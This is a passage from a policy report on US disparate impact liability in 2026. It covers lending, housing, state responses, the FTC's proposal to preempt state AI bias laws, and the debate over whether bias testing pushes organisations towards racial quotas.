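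A borrower can still argue that ECOA covers disparate impact, but the argument is harder than under Title VII because Congress never expressly wrote disparate impact into ECOA. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading. Even if courts reject it, ECOA protects lenders that followed an official rule in good faith, so a lender might escape damages for the period before the ruling.

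The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that home mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, under which the risk to lenders "remains very much alive".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices many car dealers and non-bank lenders, announced on 7 August 2026 that it would not bring disparate impact claims either. It also agreed to loosen some compliance duties in earlier settlements with car dealers. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* advises companies to keep testing outcomes anyway, partly because courts still accept statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

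#### Housing

In a 2013 rule, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out a three-step test for disparate impact claims in housing. HUD (2026) proposed on 14 January to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. The Supreme Court had already accepted such claims in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* notes. The Court was interpreting the statute, so removing the regulations would not end the claims, though judges might apply different tests.

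### What states are doing

States have moved in both directions on disparate impact. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability in lending, while an attempt in Delaware stalled. According to DCI Consulting, some states have formally adopted the Uniform Guidelines, so the four-fifths rule could survive there after the EEOC withdraws it. NFHA (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

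The federal government may challenge state disparate impact rules. The April 2025 order told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. Challenging the employment rules would be difficult, because Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. The administration would have to persuade a court that disparate impact rules require employers to discriminate.

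The federal government can also apply pressure through money and certification. In March 2026, fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued over guidance in which the federal housing department threatens to decertify state and local fair housing agencies, according to Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD's fair housing policy* (2026).

#### The July 2026 proposal

A separate FTC proposal, open for comment until 31 July 2026, is aimed at state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 had asked for it, and gave Colorado's original act as an example of a law that might "force AI models to produce false results". The proposal's argument runs as follows:

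1. The FTC Act forbids companies to deceive consumers.
2. An AI company may deceive them if it steers its model towards an undisclosed aim instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect.
3. A state law that makes a company alter accurate outputs may therefore make it deceive people.
4. Federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it.

The third step is weak when applied to bias tests. A law that requires an employer to publish selection rates does not change a model's output. Even a law that leads a developer to retrain a model need not make its output less truthful, since a score predicts whatever label the developer chose. The hospital software predicted costs accurately, and changing the label from cost to illness did not make its scores untruthful. A company could also avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what it had changed. The argument is stronger against a law that made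 a developer shift accurate scores to equalise groups, but Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that Colorado's original act did not expressly require companies to embed ideological bias.

*US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that even some supporters of overriding state AI laws doubt that the FTC's proposal would work. A policy statement would not bind the courts, and the FTC does not seem to have adopted a final version by early December.

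### Quotas or unjustified barriers

According to the executive order, disparate impact liability "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race and engage in racial balancing". The Department of Justice argues in its Title VI rule, much as it did against Colorado's original act, that an organisation that has to analyse its results by race to avoid liability may change them once it finds a gap. On this view, a bias test is the first step towards a quota. The FTC adds that almost any policy affects groups differently, so disparate impact claims have no natural limit.

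The main reply is that showing a gap is only the first step of a claim, and that looking for gaps exposes barriers that serve no purpose. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that disparate impact helps to counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". The Department of Justice judged that the harms outweigh this benefit, and added that data on outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. That answer does not cover cases like the hospital software, where a disparity can arise without anyone intending it. The Department of Justice also does not show how often organisations resort to racial balancing, and it says that limited data make its rule's costs and benefits hard to quantify.

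In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court kept disparate-impact claims available under the Fair Housing Act but required plaintiffs to show that a particular policy causes the disparity. It reasoned that liability based on statistics alone could push defendants towards "numerical quotas".

The strength of that push depends largely on how hard it is to justify a gap. If the job in the earlier example plainly needs a licence, the employer can easily defend the requirement and has little reason to balance its results. If the employer must commission a long validation study with an uncertain outcome, it will be more tempted to quietly even out the numbers. Simpler validation standards would reduce that temptation. Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines might increase it, because employers would still face private lawsuits under Title VII but would lose what National Law Review calls the "long-standing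 validation framework" for defending themselves.
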